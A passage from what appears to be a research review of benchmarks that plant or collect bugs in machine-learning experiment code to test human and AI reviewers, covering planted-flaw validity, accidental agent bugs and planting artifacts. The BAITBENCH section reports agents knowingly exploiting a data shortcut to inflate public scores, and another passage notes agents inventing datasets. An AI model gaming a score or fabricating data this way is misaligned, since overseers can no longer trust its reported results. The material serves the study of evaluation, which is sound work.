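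The researchers then removed pairs that were easy for a group of models, leaving 1,858. In 20.5% of these, the edit confounds a comparison by changing something besides the method under study. Other categories include unfair comparisons, circular tests, metrics that do not match the claim, and tests in which the method cannot help, such as evaluating a memory system on tasks that need no memory. Data leakage comes last in the table, at 2.8%, or about 52 pairs. This low share may partly reflect the filter, since leakage is a textbook error and may be easy for models to detect. The figure does not estimate how often experiments have leaks.

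A model taking the test sees both plans and must pick the sounder one, then does the same with the order reversed. It scores a point only if it picks the original both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer at least once on 7.8% of pairs, and counting those pairs as errors lowers its score to 73.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 66% of individual comparisons right but only 43% of pairs right in both orders, so it often changed its answer when the order changed.

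Comparing two plans is easier than reviewing one. When the models scored each plan separately from 0 to 100, every model's accuracy fell, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 still did best, rating the original above its flawed version 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both models tested with hints did better at the comparison when told that one plan contained a planted flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. An organizer who gives reviewers such hints will therefore overestimate how well they do in ordinary reviews.

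Models often noticed the relevant detail but misjudged its importance. One preferred a flawed plan because its leak was "explicitly disclosed". Others favoured the flawed version because it was more specific or followed common practice. Even an easily visible small edit can therefore be hard to recognise as a flaw, because the reviewer has to work out how it affects the experiment.

### How certain is the flaw?

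To check the flaws, the researchers asked 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning to review 210 pairs, one person per pair. Each reviewer first chose the better plan without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and consequential. The reviewers accepted 166 of the 210 flaws (79%).

The researchers had deliberately included many pairs that strong models got wrong, so they weighted the results to match the full benchmark. They grouped the pairs by how many of three strong models had picked the original in both orders.

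| Strong models correct | Pairs in benchmark | Flaws people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 52 of 79 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 32 of 43 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 44 of 47 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 38 of 41 (93%) |

The weighted estimate is 86% (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%). Applying the rates in the table to the whole benchmark gives about 250 doubtful pairs. Roughly 60% of these are among the 519 pairs that at most one strong model got right, which make up only 28% of the benchmark, so some of the hardest pairs are apparently hard because the supposed flaw is not a real one.

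The 86% may be too high. In the first stage, before seeing the intended flaw, reviewers picked the original plan in only 123 of the 210 pairs, picked the flawed plan in 73, and could not decide in 14. After reading the explanation, they accepted the flaw in 46 of those 73 pairs. Many had probably overlooked a real flaw, but some may have deferred to a confident explanation. Only one person reviewed each pair, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

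Filtering for difficulty can increase the share of mislabeled flaws in a benchmark. Suppose 95 of 100 planted flaws are real and five are harmless choices. A filter discards whatever a strong model flags, which removes 90% of the real flaws but only one of the harmless choices. About ten real flaws and four harmless choices remain, so nearly 30% of the supposedly difficult flaws are harmless.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used a very strict filter and still seems to have avoided this problem. The researchers had GPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the main claims from papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference, then insert an error that would invalidate one claim. The model that planted an error also tried to find it, and the researchers discarded the errors it found. Only 468 of GPT 5's 9,154 errors, about 5%, survived all the filters. Yet when people checked 59 errors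 from each model, they judged 57 of GPT 5's and 53 of Gemini's to be valid.

Aiming each error at a specific claim may have helped, because a contradiction is easier to establish than a poor choice. The two studies' percentages are also not directly comparable, because Xi and colleagues asked people whether the text contained a valid scientific error, while Ebadian and colleagues asked whether one plan was clearly worse than another. The errors that people rejected in *FLAWS* restated assumptions, reworded simplifications or described limitations already in the paper.

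The benchmark contains 713 papers with one planted error each. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, included the error among its ten most suspicious passages 39.1% of the time. But success depended on which model had planted the error. GPT 5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own, and the other four models also did worse on GPT 5's errors. Changing the model that plants the bugs can therefore change the same reviewer's detection rate.

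### Realism against certainty

When reviewers rejected a flaw in *Tampered ML*, they usually agreed that the edit changed the method but not that it clearly made the experiment worse. One reviewer wrote, "I think both are valid choices, and probably both should be reported". The model that planted the flaw had made it look like a choice a competent researcher would make, and the reviewer accepted it as a valid one.

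The conflict between making a flaw look natural and making it certainly wrong affects some errors much more than others. A slip is code that does not do what its author evidently intended, such as returning sorted positions instead of ranks. It can look entirely natural and still be certainly wrong, because nobody who understood it would defend it. A poor choice is code that does what its author intended when something else would have been better. The more defensible the choice looks, the less certain it is that a reviewer should object.

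In the authorship project, raising the smoothing constant from the clean version's 0.2 to 5.0 lowers accuracy. An organizer could make the bug more realistic by planting 0.5, which looks like an ordinary setting. But accuracy would then probably fall less, perhaps by no more than the normal variation between runs. There may be no value that both looks ordinary and clearly lowers accuracy.

Running the experiment, as BuggyMLE does, can show that a vocabulary limit of 3,000 words lowers the score in one project, even if the limit looks reasonable. But a lower score doesn't prove that whoever chose the limit made an error, because almost every experiment has some setting that someone could improve. If reviewers can't test the setting, their failure to object to it is weak evidence about their skill. The problem is worse for a research plan, which has no score to measure. Ebadian and colleagues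 acknowledge that some disagreements about design could be settled only by running both experiments.

One of the main reasons to plant bugs is to know for certain what is wrong with the code. McAleese and colleagues found that people who compared critiques of code agreed with one another more often when they had a description of a known bug. This advantage disappears if it is debatable whether the planted change is a bug.

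Doubtful flaws also distort the detection rate. Let v be the share of planted flaws that are real, d the reviewer's detection rate on those, and a the share of harmless choices to which the reviewer objects. Then

measured rate = v × d + (1 − v) × a.

Suppose a careful reviewer finds 80% of real flaws and objects to 20% of harmless choices, while a suspicious reviewer objects to 75% of both.

| Share of planted flaws that are real | Careful reviewer's measured rate | Suspicious reviewer's measured rate |
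|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 75% |
| 86% | 72% | 75% |
| 66% | 60% | 75% |

A careful reviewer loses points for correctly judging choices to be harmless, so the test ranks a less careful reviewer first. Ebadian and colleagues made reviewers choose between two plans, which prevents anyone from scoring well by objecting to everything. Adding clean experiments to an ordinary review test serves the same purpose.

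Keeping only the flaws that an expert recognizes without help would give the test better labels but make it too easy. In the 123 pairs where people had picked the original plan before seeing the explanation, they accepted 93% of the flaws and rejected none outright. But this filter would also discard 52 of the 166 accepted flaws (31%), which are probably among the more subtle ones.

It would be better to keep both groups and report them separately. For slips, one explanation of what the code does should be enough to establish the error. For choices, the organizer should measure the effect where possible and ask several experts independently whether a reviewer should object. If only three out of five say yes, the flaw can still be useful for training or discussion, but overlooking it should not count as a definite miss.

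### Plausible errors and typical errors

A realism rating applies to a single bug, so it doesn't measure whether a set of bugs resembles the range of errors an agent makes. A hundred copies of the same bug, such as a misplaced line that switches a network into training mode, might each get a 5, even though an agent's errors are more varied.

Neither BuggyMLE nor *Tampered ML* measures whether its flaws match the errors agents make unprompted. Wu and colleagues conclude that their bugs "closely mirror real-world ML defects", but the ratings support only the weaker claim that many of the bugs could occur. Ebadian and colleagues explicitly leave open how often such flaws occur in practice and whether models introduce them when designing experiments.

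The flaw tables cannot fill this gap. Leakage makes up 2.8% of the flaws in *Tampered ML* and about 4% of the hits in the rough mix drawn from Fei and colleagues' audit. These figures are close, but they are based on different categories and very different filters. The most common flaw in the rough mix, code that departs from the described method, cannot occur in a plan without code.

An organizer who keeps only bugs rated as looking human may also discard some errors that are typical of agents. Bugs based on invented facts about a dataset were rated 1, yet some of the agents that Luo and colleagues tested did invent a dataset. An agent may do this without being asked to cheat, though a person who did it would probably be committing fraud. The injector also often adds comments to justify its edits, and reviewers might learn to treat these comments as clues.

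A direct test would be to add real agent errors to the bugs being rated, without telling the raters which are which. If the real errors also average 3.4, the planted bugs have passed one useful check. If many real errors get a 1, the scale measures resemblance to human mistakes and is a poor filter for this purpose. The organizer would also need to compare the two sets by their mix of bugs, how the bugs behave and how difficult they are.

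McAleese and colleagues suggested in 2024 that researchers could train models to insert subtle errors of the kind that models naturally make. This training would require a collection of natural errors. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared the bugs an agent plants on request with those it makes by accident, which neither of the two main studies did, and found that they differ in type.

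## Bugs that arise by accident

Another way to get a bug is to give an agent ordinary work, wait for it to make a mistake, and keep the result. Because an agent made the error, nobody has to judge whether one could have. The hard part is noticing the error. In ordinary software a failing test reveals it automatically, but many serious errors in research code don't cause any test to fail.

### Adding a feature until a test fails

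Sonwane and colleagues took this approach with BugPilot in October 2025. They started with 128 open-source Python projects and a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent explores a project, picks a suitable feature and adds it, with instructions not to break anything that already works. A script then runs the project's existing tests. If any fail, the researchers keep the faulty project, and a language model writes a bug report from the test output. If every test passes, the agent keeps changing the code until one fails, according to their outline of the method. Bugs from these later rounds may not be accidental if the model can tell that the researchers want bugs.

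As a control, the researchers told the same agent to insert a bug. They also compared both sets with the bugs that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made for *SWE-smith*, mostly by altering single functions with fixed rules or a language model. Two further collections come from human programmers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and R2E-Gym consists of human edits that researchers undid.

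| Collection | Repaired by Claude Sonnet 4 | Repaired by GPT-5 | Repaired by GPT-4o | Files changed | Net lines added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% | 1.2 | 6 |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% | 2.6 | 36 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% | 1.2 | −3 |
| BugPilot, bug requested | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 1.3 | 12 |
| BugPilot, feature requested | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4.2 | 416 |

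Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 repaired the accidental bugs least often, while GPT-4o repaired the requested bugs even less often than the accidental ones. But harder bugs are not necessarily more realistic. Claude's repair rate on SWE-smith falls between its rates on the two human collections, while its rate on the accidental bugs is more than 20 points below its rate on either human collection. For GPT-5, SWE-smith's bugs were easier than those in the human collections, and the accidental bugs were harder.

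Sonwane and colleagues sorted the bugs into ten types, such as faulty conditions, missing imports and badly handled files. The accidental bugs are spread across these types more evenly than the SWE-smith bugs or the requested ones, much like the human bugs. SWE-smith has a large excess of faulty conditions and other logic errors. Most of the requested bugs fall into two types: stored information that goes out of date, and data that one part of a program changes without another part expecting it.

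The control's range was narrow because its prompt suggested those two types. The prompt specified bugs that nobody could find without a debugger, and its examples included shared lists and hidden changes to global variables. A more open request, like the one in BuggyMLE, might have produced a wider range. A language model devised the ten types and assigned each bug to one, partly using bug reports that were often written by a model. The types are so broad that two bugs of the same type may have little in common.

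The researchers also tested whether accidental bugs are better for training. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,621 successful repairs of bugs from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which then resolved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on about 1,200 more repairs raised this to 51.9% with accidental bugs, 50.7% with R2E-Gym and 50.5% with SWE-smith, while requested bugs brought no gain. The two-point gain from accidental bugs is only ten of the benchmark's 500 issues. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the same extra training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on them raised it to 42.2%. These results slightly favour accidental bugs for teaching repair. The experiments did not test whether a reviewer would learn to find more errors.

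### Natural for a person or for an agent

A BugPilot edit of 416 lines across four files is much larger than the human fixes in SWE-bench Verified, which add about six lines. This is partly because the prompt required a complex change involving at least two files. About half of the files are new, and about half of the lines are documentation. The comparison is also uneven because the six lines only repair a bug, while the 416 lines make up a whole feature, in which the mistake may be a single line.

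Some of the supposed bugs are arguably not mistakes in the code. In Faker, a library that generates made-up data, the agent added a module about technology. A test failed because it compared the available modules with a fixed list that did not include the new one. In another case, the failing test printed "congrats, you improved a contrast!" with a request to update the stored values. The agent should have updated both tests, but a reviewer could reasonably call the new code correct.

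Sonwane and colleagues call their bugs natural because the types resemble those of human bugs, but human bugs are the wrong standard for someone who reviews agents' work. If agents usually write hundreds of lines at a time, a small mistake buried in a large change is natural for them, unlike an isolated one-line slip. A bug that an agent makes while honestly trying to add a feature is by definition a real error, whatever its size.

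An accidental bug may still be unlike those in the work under review if the agent made it in different circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4 adding a feature of its own choice to a mature library, with tests and a settled design, is in a different situation from a late-2026 model running an experiment that has a deadline and a target score but may have neither tests nor a settled design. An organizer should therefore use the same model, tools, time limit and kind of task as in the real work. Collecting bugs this way gets more expensive as agents improve, and Sonwane and colleagues expect that a strong model may eventually stop producing bugs when it adds features.

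### Rewriting a function from its description

About 8% of the SWE-smith collection consists of accidental bugs. To produce them, Yang, Lieret and colleagues removed the body of a function and asked a model to rewrite it from the name, the description and the rest of the file, without mentioning bugs. Of these rewrites, 35% broke at least one test, compared with 56% when the researchers asked for a bug. The other 65% were either correct or wrong in ways the tests did not cover.

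A small model resolved 8.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on repairs of the accidental bugs, and 5.7% after training on repairs of the requested ones. But training on edits made by fixed rules gave 8.6%, and reversed human changes gave 9.2%, both well within the margin of error of the 8.8% result. Rule-made edits are no more natural than requested bugs, so naturalness probably does not explain the accidental bugs' advantage.

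For *SWE-Synth*, Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a collection of bugs by having a model rewrite functions and classes in seven projects. They generated 21,804 versions and kept the 9,459 that ran but failed a test. In one of these, the model encoded data as text with a similar but wrong function. The two functions' outputs differ only slightly, so the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice.

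Pham and colleagues then showed a mix of these bugs and real human ones to 11 people with Python experience. Of their 377 answers, 55% were correct, barely better than guessing. The participants recognized 65% of the real bugs but only 45% of the synthetic ones, mainly because they tended to answer "real". This is good evidence that the bugs look human, at least to people who see a short piece of code with its fix and a description. It does not show that the bugs are as common or as hard to find as human ones.

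An organizer could apply the same method to research code by hiding the function that splits the data or computes the score and having an agent rewrite it. The organizer can then check the new function without a test by running it and the original on the same data and comparing the outputs. The method cannot produce an untuned baseline or a badly chosen question, because someone else has already decided what the function is for.

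### Undoing, replaying and transplanting

Version histories contain many bugs along with their fixes, and undoing a fix brings back the bug. Reversing the recorded edit usually fails, because later changes have moved or altered the surrounding code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the current files to remove the effect of an old change. In a trial on 100 known bugs from the web framework Django, this recovered 92, and 84 of those broke exactly the same tests as the original. If the old change added a feature, however, undoing it removes the feature and does not restore a mistake.

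An agent's logs are a better source for this purpose, because they show errors that the agent made and later fixed. An organizer can return to the version before the fix, finish the experiment from there and give it to a reviewer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a related source, keeping its agent's failed attempts to fix bugs as new, more tangled bugs. Simply asking for bugs led to superficial one-line edits.

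*Replaying* an error means giving reviewers a past experiment exactly as the agent left it. The code, logs and report fit together as they do in ordinary work because nobody has edited them. The 800 runs that Fei and colleagues released are an obvious source, although someone would have to confirm each error because an AI judge assigned the labels. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited another possible source, 96 agent-written code repositories, and found problems in 28, most often code that departed substantially from the paper (ten cases) and leakage (seven). Many other systems release too little to replay. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 83% of systems release code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records.

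A replayed experiment may also contain errors that nobody has recorded, and these can affect how a reviewer handles the known one. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had models add one bug each to programs that already contained human bugs. In a trial with 135 programs, a model repaired fewer programs with both kinds of bug than with either kind alone. The researchers attribute this to interactions between the bugs, but needing two repairs would lower the success rate even without interactions. For example, a model that fixes each bug half the time, independently, will fix both only a quarter of the time.

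Granger and colleagues requested their bugs because they thought collecting natural model errors at scale was infeasible. Public code is rarely labeled to show which lines a model wrote, and many companies keep their code private. A lab that runs its own agents and keeps the logs avoids both problems.

*Transplanting* copies a caught error into another project. To transplant the weather forecasting error, an organizer would find another experiment that averages over a grid, make the same half-finished repair there, and include the crash in the log. This copies the cause of the error along with the faulty line.

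Two projects automate the transplanting of human bugs into new code. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) trained models on 5,007 pairs of correct and faulty functions, then used them to insert similar faults into the cloud software OpenStack. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) used 10,310 pairs of accepted and rejected answers to programming problems. A laboratory with enough examples of its agents' mistakes could train a model on them in the same way. But a transplanted error is still a planted bug, and it may be harmless or implausible in the new code.

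### Tasks with known traps

If an organizer knows which mistake a task invites, they can prepare a way to detect it in advance, as Luo and colleagues did with noisy test labels. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, built three tasks with a shortcut in the data. In one, each record comes from a source such as a user or device, and the value to predict is

value = learnable part + source's own offset + noise.

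The training and public test data contain the same sources, so an agent can greatly improve its public score by averaging each source's training records to estimate that source's offset. This does not help on a hidden test set that contains only new sources. The gap between the two scores reveals the shortcut even though the code runs without errors.

Seven agents attempted each task many times. On this task, 82.5% of the AI judges' verdicts were that the final solution used the shortcut. The figure was 72.5% for a task with near-copies of training records in the test set, and 16.3% for a task with purely random labels. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60% to 54%.

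Agents made many of these errors knowingly. Six of the seven agents showed that they recognized the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both judges marked as using a shortcut. The first version of the prompt also set only a high public score as the goal, and looking up a known user's past values is legitimate if the model will serve the same users. An organizer should state that the result must hold for new sources, and separate the runs in which the agent knowingly ignored this from those in which it overlooked the overlap. Both kinds are useful for testing reviewers, but only the second contains honest mistakes.

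Trap tasks yield realistic examples of errors that someone thought of beforehand. Finding the others requires checking ordinary experiments.

### Confirming an error that breaks no test

BugPilot, *SWE-Synth* and SWE-smith all discard any version of the code that passes the tests, so they discard silent errors along with correct code. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared agents' repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests with the human repairs and found that 29.6% behaved differently, which gives an idea of how much tests can miss. Not every difference is an error, since two acceptable programs can behave differently in unusual cases.

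Wei and colleagues hid their bugs by removing or weakening the tests that exposed them. No failing test then alerts the reviewer to the bug, but the organizer still has proof that it exists. This method works only for bugs that a test has caught, and most experiments have no tests.

Rerunning the agent's code is not enough to catch its errors, because the same code will repeat them. In *Beyond the Text*, 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, but eight of those still had code that did not support their papers' claims. An *independent rerun* starts from the research question and the raw data, and whoever does it must not see the agent's code.

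Suppose an agent reports that a new method beats the baseline by 3 points. A second team writes its own version and finds a gain of 0.5 points. Repeating the training changes either figure by only about 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The team then swaps parts between the two programs one at a time. The gain stays at 0.5 when the team's program uses the agent's metric, but rises to 3 when it uses the agent's data split. The team inspects the split and finds the same patients in the training and test data.

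The disagreement alone would not have shown whether the original or the rerun was wrong. If 20 of 100 experiments contain an error that changes the result, a rerun might repeat the error in six of them and expose the other 14. It might also introduce its own error in eight of the 80 sound experiments. The laboratory would then have 22 disagreements, more than a third of them caused by the rerun, and six wrong results that appear confirmed. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), in which agents reproduced social science results from the papers' descriptions, traces each mismatch to its source, which may be the original paper or its data, the summary of its methods, or the agent that wrote the new code.

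Using AI agents for the rerun makes it cheaper but increases the number of shared errors. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of one program, written by agents, and counted 429 cases of versions failing together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification given to every agent. Switching to another model may help less than expected, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. At least some reruns should therefore involve a person who checks how the agents interpreted the original question.

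When someone already suspects a particular line, a *corrected reference* is quicker than a full rerun. It is a copy of the experiment that differs only in the suspected error:

1. Save the agent's files and reproduce its reported result.
2. Correct the suspected error and nothing else.
3. Run both versions several times with the same set of random seeds.
4. Check that the size of the change fits the explanation.
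5. Have someone who did not make the correction judge whether it was necessary.

The weather forecasting error passes the fourth check almost perfectly, because correcting it changes the result by the factor expected from the mixed-up dimensions. The fifth check matters most for a wrong metric, because switching metrics will certainly change the number and the only question is whether the agent should have used the other one.

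### Why caught errors are mostly easy ones

A laboratory that saves every error it happens to notice will build up a misleading collection. The figures in this example are invented:

| Kind of error | Errors made | Chance of being caught | Errors collected | Share of errors made | Share of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 500 | 95% | 475 | 50% | 83% |
| Odd-looking result | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30% | 16% |
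| Plausible wrong result | 200 | 5% | 10 | 20% | 2% |

A collection of real errors can consist mostly of crashes, so a reviewer tested on it would rarely see a plausible wrong result. *SelfHeal* (2026) found more than ten times as many crashes as wrong outputs among agent-software bugs that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, although the wrong outputs were much harder to debug. Part of the difference may be that crashes are more common, but people also have more reason to ask for help when a program stops.

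*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 bugs that users encountered after a release with the same number that developers caught before release. In C and C++ programs, the bugs that escaped testing took longer to fix and needed more complex changes. In Java programs, the two groups took similar effort to fix.

If the laboratory knows the chance of catching each kind of error, it can weight each example by one divided by that chance. Each of the ten plausible wrong results would then count as 20, which restores the total of 200. But the ten that someone caught are probably the easiest of the 200 to catch, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

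The laboratory can avoid much of this bias by checking randomly chosen experiments with independent reruns, keeping every error found, and recording how each was found. Errors that only the rerun exposed are especially valuable because an ordinary review would have missed them. Errors discovered after the laboratory has accepted a result, for instance when a follow-up experiment fails, are valuable for the same reason. Similarly, all 5,007 bugs in the training data for *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* had reached released software before anyone fixed them.

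## Planting artifacts and reviewers who learn them

An organizer can copy an agent's error exactly and still leave signs that it was planted, such as a results file older than the code that supposedly produced it. If the organizer tells reviewers after each drill where the bug was, they may learn to look for such signs. Their drill scores will then rise even if they get no better at finding real errors.

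### Six kinds of clue

A planting artifact is a feature that planted bugs have and real errors lack, which lets a reviewer spot the planting. It can help a reviewer even if it does not accompany every planted bug, as long as it is more common around planted bugs than in the rest of the code.

| Planting artifact | Example | Shortcut for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comment that justifies the change | "Use all rows for a more stable estimate", above a leak | Search for comments that defend a choice |
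| Break in style | One function has long variable names in a file full of short ones | Read only the lines that look out of place |
| Edit out of step with the project's history | The code computes accuracy, but the saved log lists recall | Compare dates and logs with the code |
| Favoured place | The bug is always in the function that splits the data | Open that function first |
| Exactly one bug per task | Twenty experiments with one bug each | Stop after one find, and guess if there is none |
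| Bug rate far above the real one | Half of all experiments have a serious flaw | Report anything slightly odd |

The agent that planted BuggyMLE's bugs often added comments justifying them, and *Tampered ML* had a separate check for such cues. Deleting all such comments is risky, because agents also justify their real errors. If half of an agent's preprocessing steps have a comment and none of the planted ones do, the missing comment reveals the planted bug. The organizer should aim to make these comments as frequent in the planted code as in the agent's ordinary code.

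Editing finished work can easily make it contradict its own records. Suppose an organizer changes how an experiment splits its data to plant a leakage bug, but keeps the old log. The log lists 8,000 training rows, and the new code produces 9,600. A reviewer can find the bug by comparing the two numbers, without knowing what leakage is. Rerunning the experiment after planting the bug removes the mismatch. But if the organizer reruns only the experiments with planted bugs, those experiments will have newer file dates than the others.

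Putting one bug in every task also hides false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 language models review code that describes computer hardware. Each model saw a correct and a faulty version of each of 114 designs, one at a time. GPT-4.1 accepted only 2% of the faulty versions but rejected 59% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted about 4% of the faulty versions and rejected 2% of the correct ones. A test with only faulty designs would have ranked GPT-4.1 above Claude Haiku 5.5, although its warnings are far less reliable.

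### How feedback teaches the clue

A course might have 20 drills, each with one bug and a comment that justifies the change. If the bugs are split evenly among ten kinds, the reviewer sees two examples of each kind of bug and 20 examples of the comment. The comment is much easier to learn because it looks similar every time and recognizing it requires no understanding of the experiment.

Let s be the share of errors that the reviewer finds by understanding the experiment, c the share of planted bugs that have the clue, and a how often the reviewer makes use of it. If these are independent, then

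measured detection rate = s + (1 − s) × c × a.

The table shows the result for a reviewer with s = 40% when 80% of planted bugs have the clue.

| How often the reviewer uses the clue | Planted bugs found | Real errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 40% |
| A quarter of the time | 52% | 40% |
| Half of the time | 64% | 40% |
| Always | 88% | 40% |

An organizer who saw only the middle column would conclude that the course was a great success. The real detection rate could even fall if reviewers spent less time checking the data and more time hunting for comments.

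Neural networks trained to find small bugs in Python functions showed a similar effect. In *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt trained one network on a fixed set of a million functions and another on a steady supply of new examples, with randomly planted bugs in both cases. When the test bugs were planted in the same way, the new examples raised the share of functions the network got completely right from 62% to 69%. On 2,374 real bugs, the share rose only from 20% to 21%. With a different network design, the share rose from 51% to 64% on planted bugs and from 17% to 21% on real ones, so some of the gain did carry over.

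One of the clues was probably the choice of symbol. The best version of the first network design located 96% of planted bugs that used a wrong assignment operator, such as `+=` instead of `=`, but only 20% of real bugs of the same kind. Allamanis and colleagues suggest that this is because plain `=` is by far the most common assignment operator. A random replacement therefore usually produces a rare symbol, and a network can do well by flagging rare symbols.

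Learning from planted bugs can also make a reviewer ignore some real errors. McAleese and colleagues found that their AI critic, trained mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted, learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those bugs. It still did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with comparable training.

Google's developers also came to anticipate mutants. However, none of this evidence comes from people reviewing machine learning experiments, and it does not show how quickly those reviewers would learn such clues. People may need far fewer examples than a neural network to notice a repeated comment. They can also talk to one another, so one reviewer's discovery could spoil the test for a whole team.

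### Fuzzers and the path of least resistance

A fuzzer looks for bugs in a program by feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using more than 80 years of processor time. Most of the bugs came from a tool called LAVA. In its simplest form, LAVA plants a memory error that occurs only if a few bytes of the input match a particular number.

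That number is written in the program, which makes it a planting artifact. In one set of trials, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs, but it found 655 when the researchers gave it a list of constants taken from the program file. Real bugs usually depend on the input in more complicated ways, so the same list would help much less. LAVA's developers later made some bugs depend on an equation with three input values. Several fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to 0 or 1, which left an equation almost as simple as the original check.

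The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This result exaggerates the difference between planted and real bugs. Most of the real bugs crash visibly only with a memory checker, which the researchers had not switched on, and 17 occur only with command-line options they did not use. The real bugs had also survived years of earlier testing. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one of the programs.

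The position of the bugs better explains why the planted ones were easier to find. In three programs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Bundt and colleagues found that to reach two real bugs in one of these programs, a fuzzer would have to get through at least two functions outside that code. LAVA plants bugs along the path that a known working input takes through the program, which guarantees that some input can trigger each bug.

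An organizer who confirms every planted bug by running the main script would create the same bias. The planted bugs would all be in code that runs every time, while an agent's real errors might also be in the code that resumes an interrupted training run or handles missing files. Reviewers who read only the main script would then do much better on the test than in practice.

### Real and planted bugs in the same designs

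Comparisons between planted and real bugs often use different programs for each, and those programs may differ in difficulty. Mahmud avoided this problem with 42 hardware designs that each had a real error made by a language model and a mutant made by a single rule-based edit. In 504 reviews of each kind, the 12 models missed the real error 28 times and the mutant 9 times. The detection rates were close, at 94% and 98%, but the models missed about three times as many real errors. Ten of the 12 models missed more real errors than mutants.

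Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a real error is part of code that a model generated to look right. The kind of error was not the same in each pair, so the mix of kinds may account for some of the difference. The gap also depends on the reviewer, and was much larger for Jingxuan He and colleagues' detector, which had trained on planted bugs.

### Reviewers who expect a bug

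Airport security officers see far more projected threats than real ones, and the projected images are imperfect. In the study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, officers judged that 24% of these images had visible artifacts, and they also complained about unrealistic scenarios. An officer who recognizes a projected image by its artifacts will get credit for detecting a threat. The ratings do not show how often officers rely on artifacts.

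A high rate of planted threats or bugs can also inflate the score considerably. Suppose a reviewer gives each experiment a suspicion score. Sound experiments score 0 on average and flawed ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer chooses the threshold that minimizes mistakes and rejects everything above it.

| Share of experiments with a flaw | Best threshold | Flawed experiments caught | Sound experiments rejected |
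|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 62% | 5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three cases but catches far fewer flaws when they are rare. The drop would be smaller if the reviewer considered a missed flaw worse than a false alarm. If a miss counted 19 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold at a 5% flaw rate would be 1.0 again. Airport officers show the same pattern, but their figures cannot be used to calculate a correction factor for code review, where one experiment can take hours and contain several errors.

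### Asking judges which bugs are planted

The most direct check for planting artifacts is to mix planted bugs with real errors and ask someone to tell them apart:

1. Collect confirmed errors of both sorts, matched by kind, project and size.
2. Present them in the same format, including everything that a reviewer would normally see.
3. Ask experts which ones are planted, or train a classifier on some projects and test it on others.
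4. Include some planted bugs with deliberately obvious clues, to check that the judges can recognize them.
5. Compare the judges' accuracy with chance, which is 50% if there are equal numbers of each.

When a classifier is used to test for planting artifacts, both groups of code it compares have to contain errors. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell code with an inserted bug from good code, and this was difficult for small models. That was a sensible check for obvious signs of tampering, but a classifier could also have succeeded by detecting the bug itself.

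In a much stricter version, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026, *WitnessGym*) matched each of 700 bugs that an AI agent had planted in Java projects with a historical bug of similar size from the same project. Two language models were shown each pair and asked which edit was more realistic. They picked the historical bug 51.6% and 52.1% of the time. When the researchers added needless helper functions or unnatural comments to 100 of the planted bugs, the models' accuracy rose to 92% and 84.5%. This makes it unlikely that the near-chance results came from the models being unable to recognize any planted bugs.

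The result covers only those two judges, working from the edits alone. They could not have used other clues, such as a favoured place in the project for planted bugs or an inconsistent log. When either model judged the same edit by itself several times, any two of its answers agreed only about 60% of the time.

### How many judgements are enough

Pham and colleagues' study of 11 people can serve as an example of how to calculate the uncertainty. The participants labelled 208 of 377 bugs correctly, or 55.2%. If p is the accuracy and n the number of answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

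p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n),

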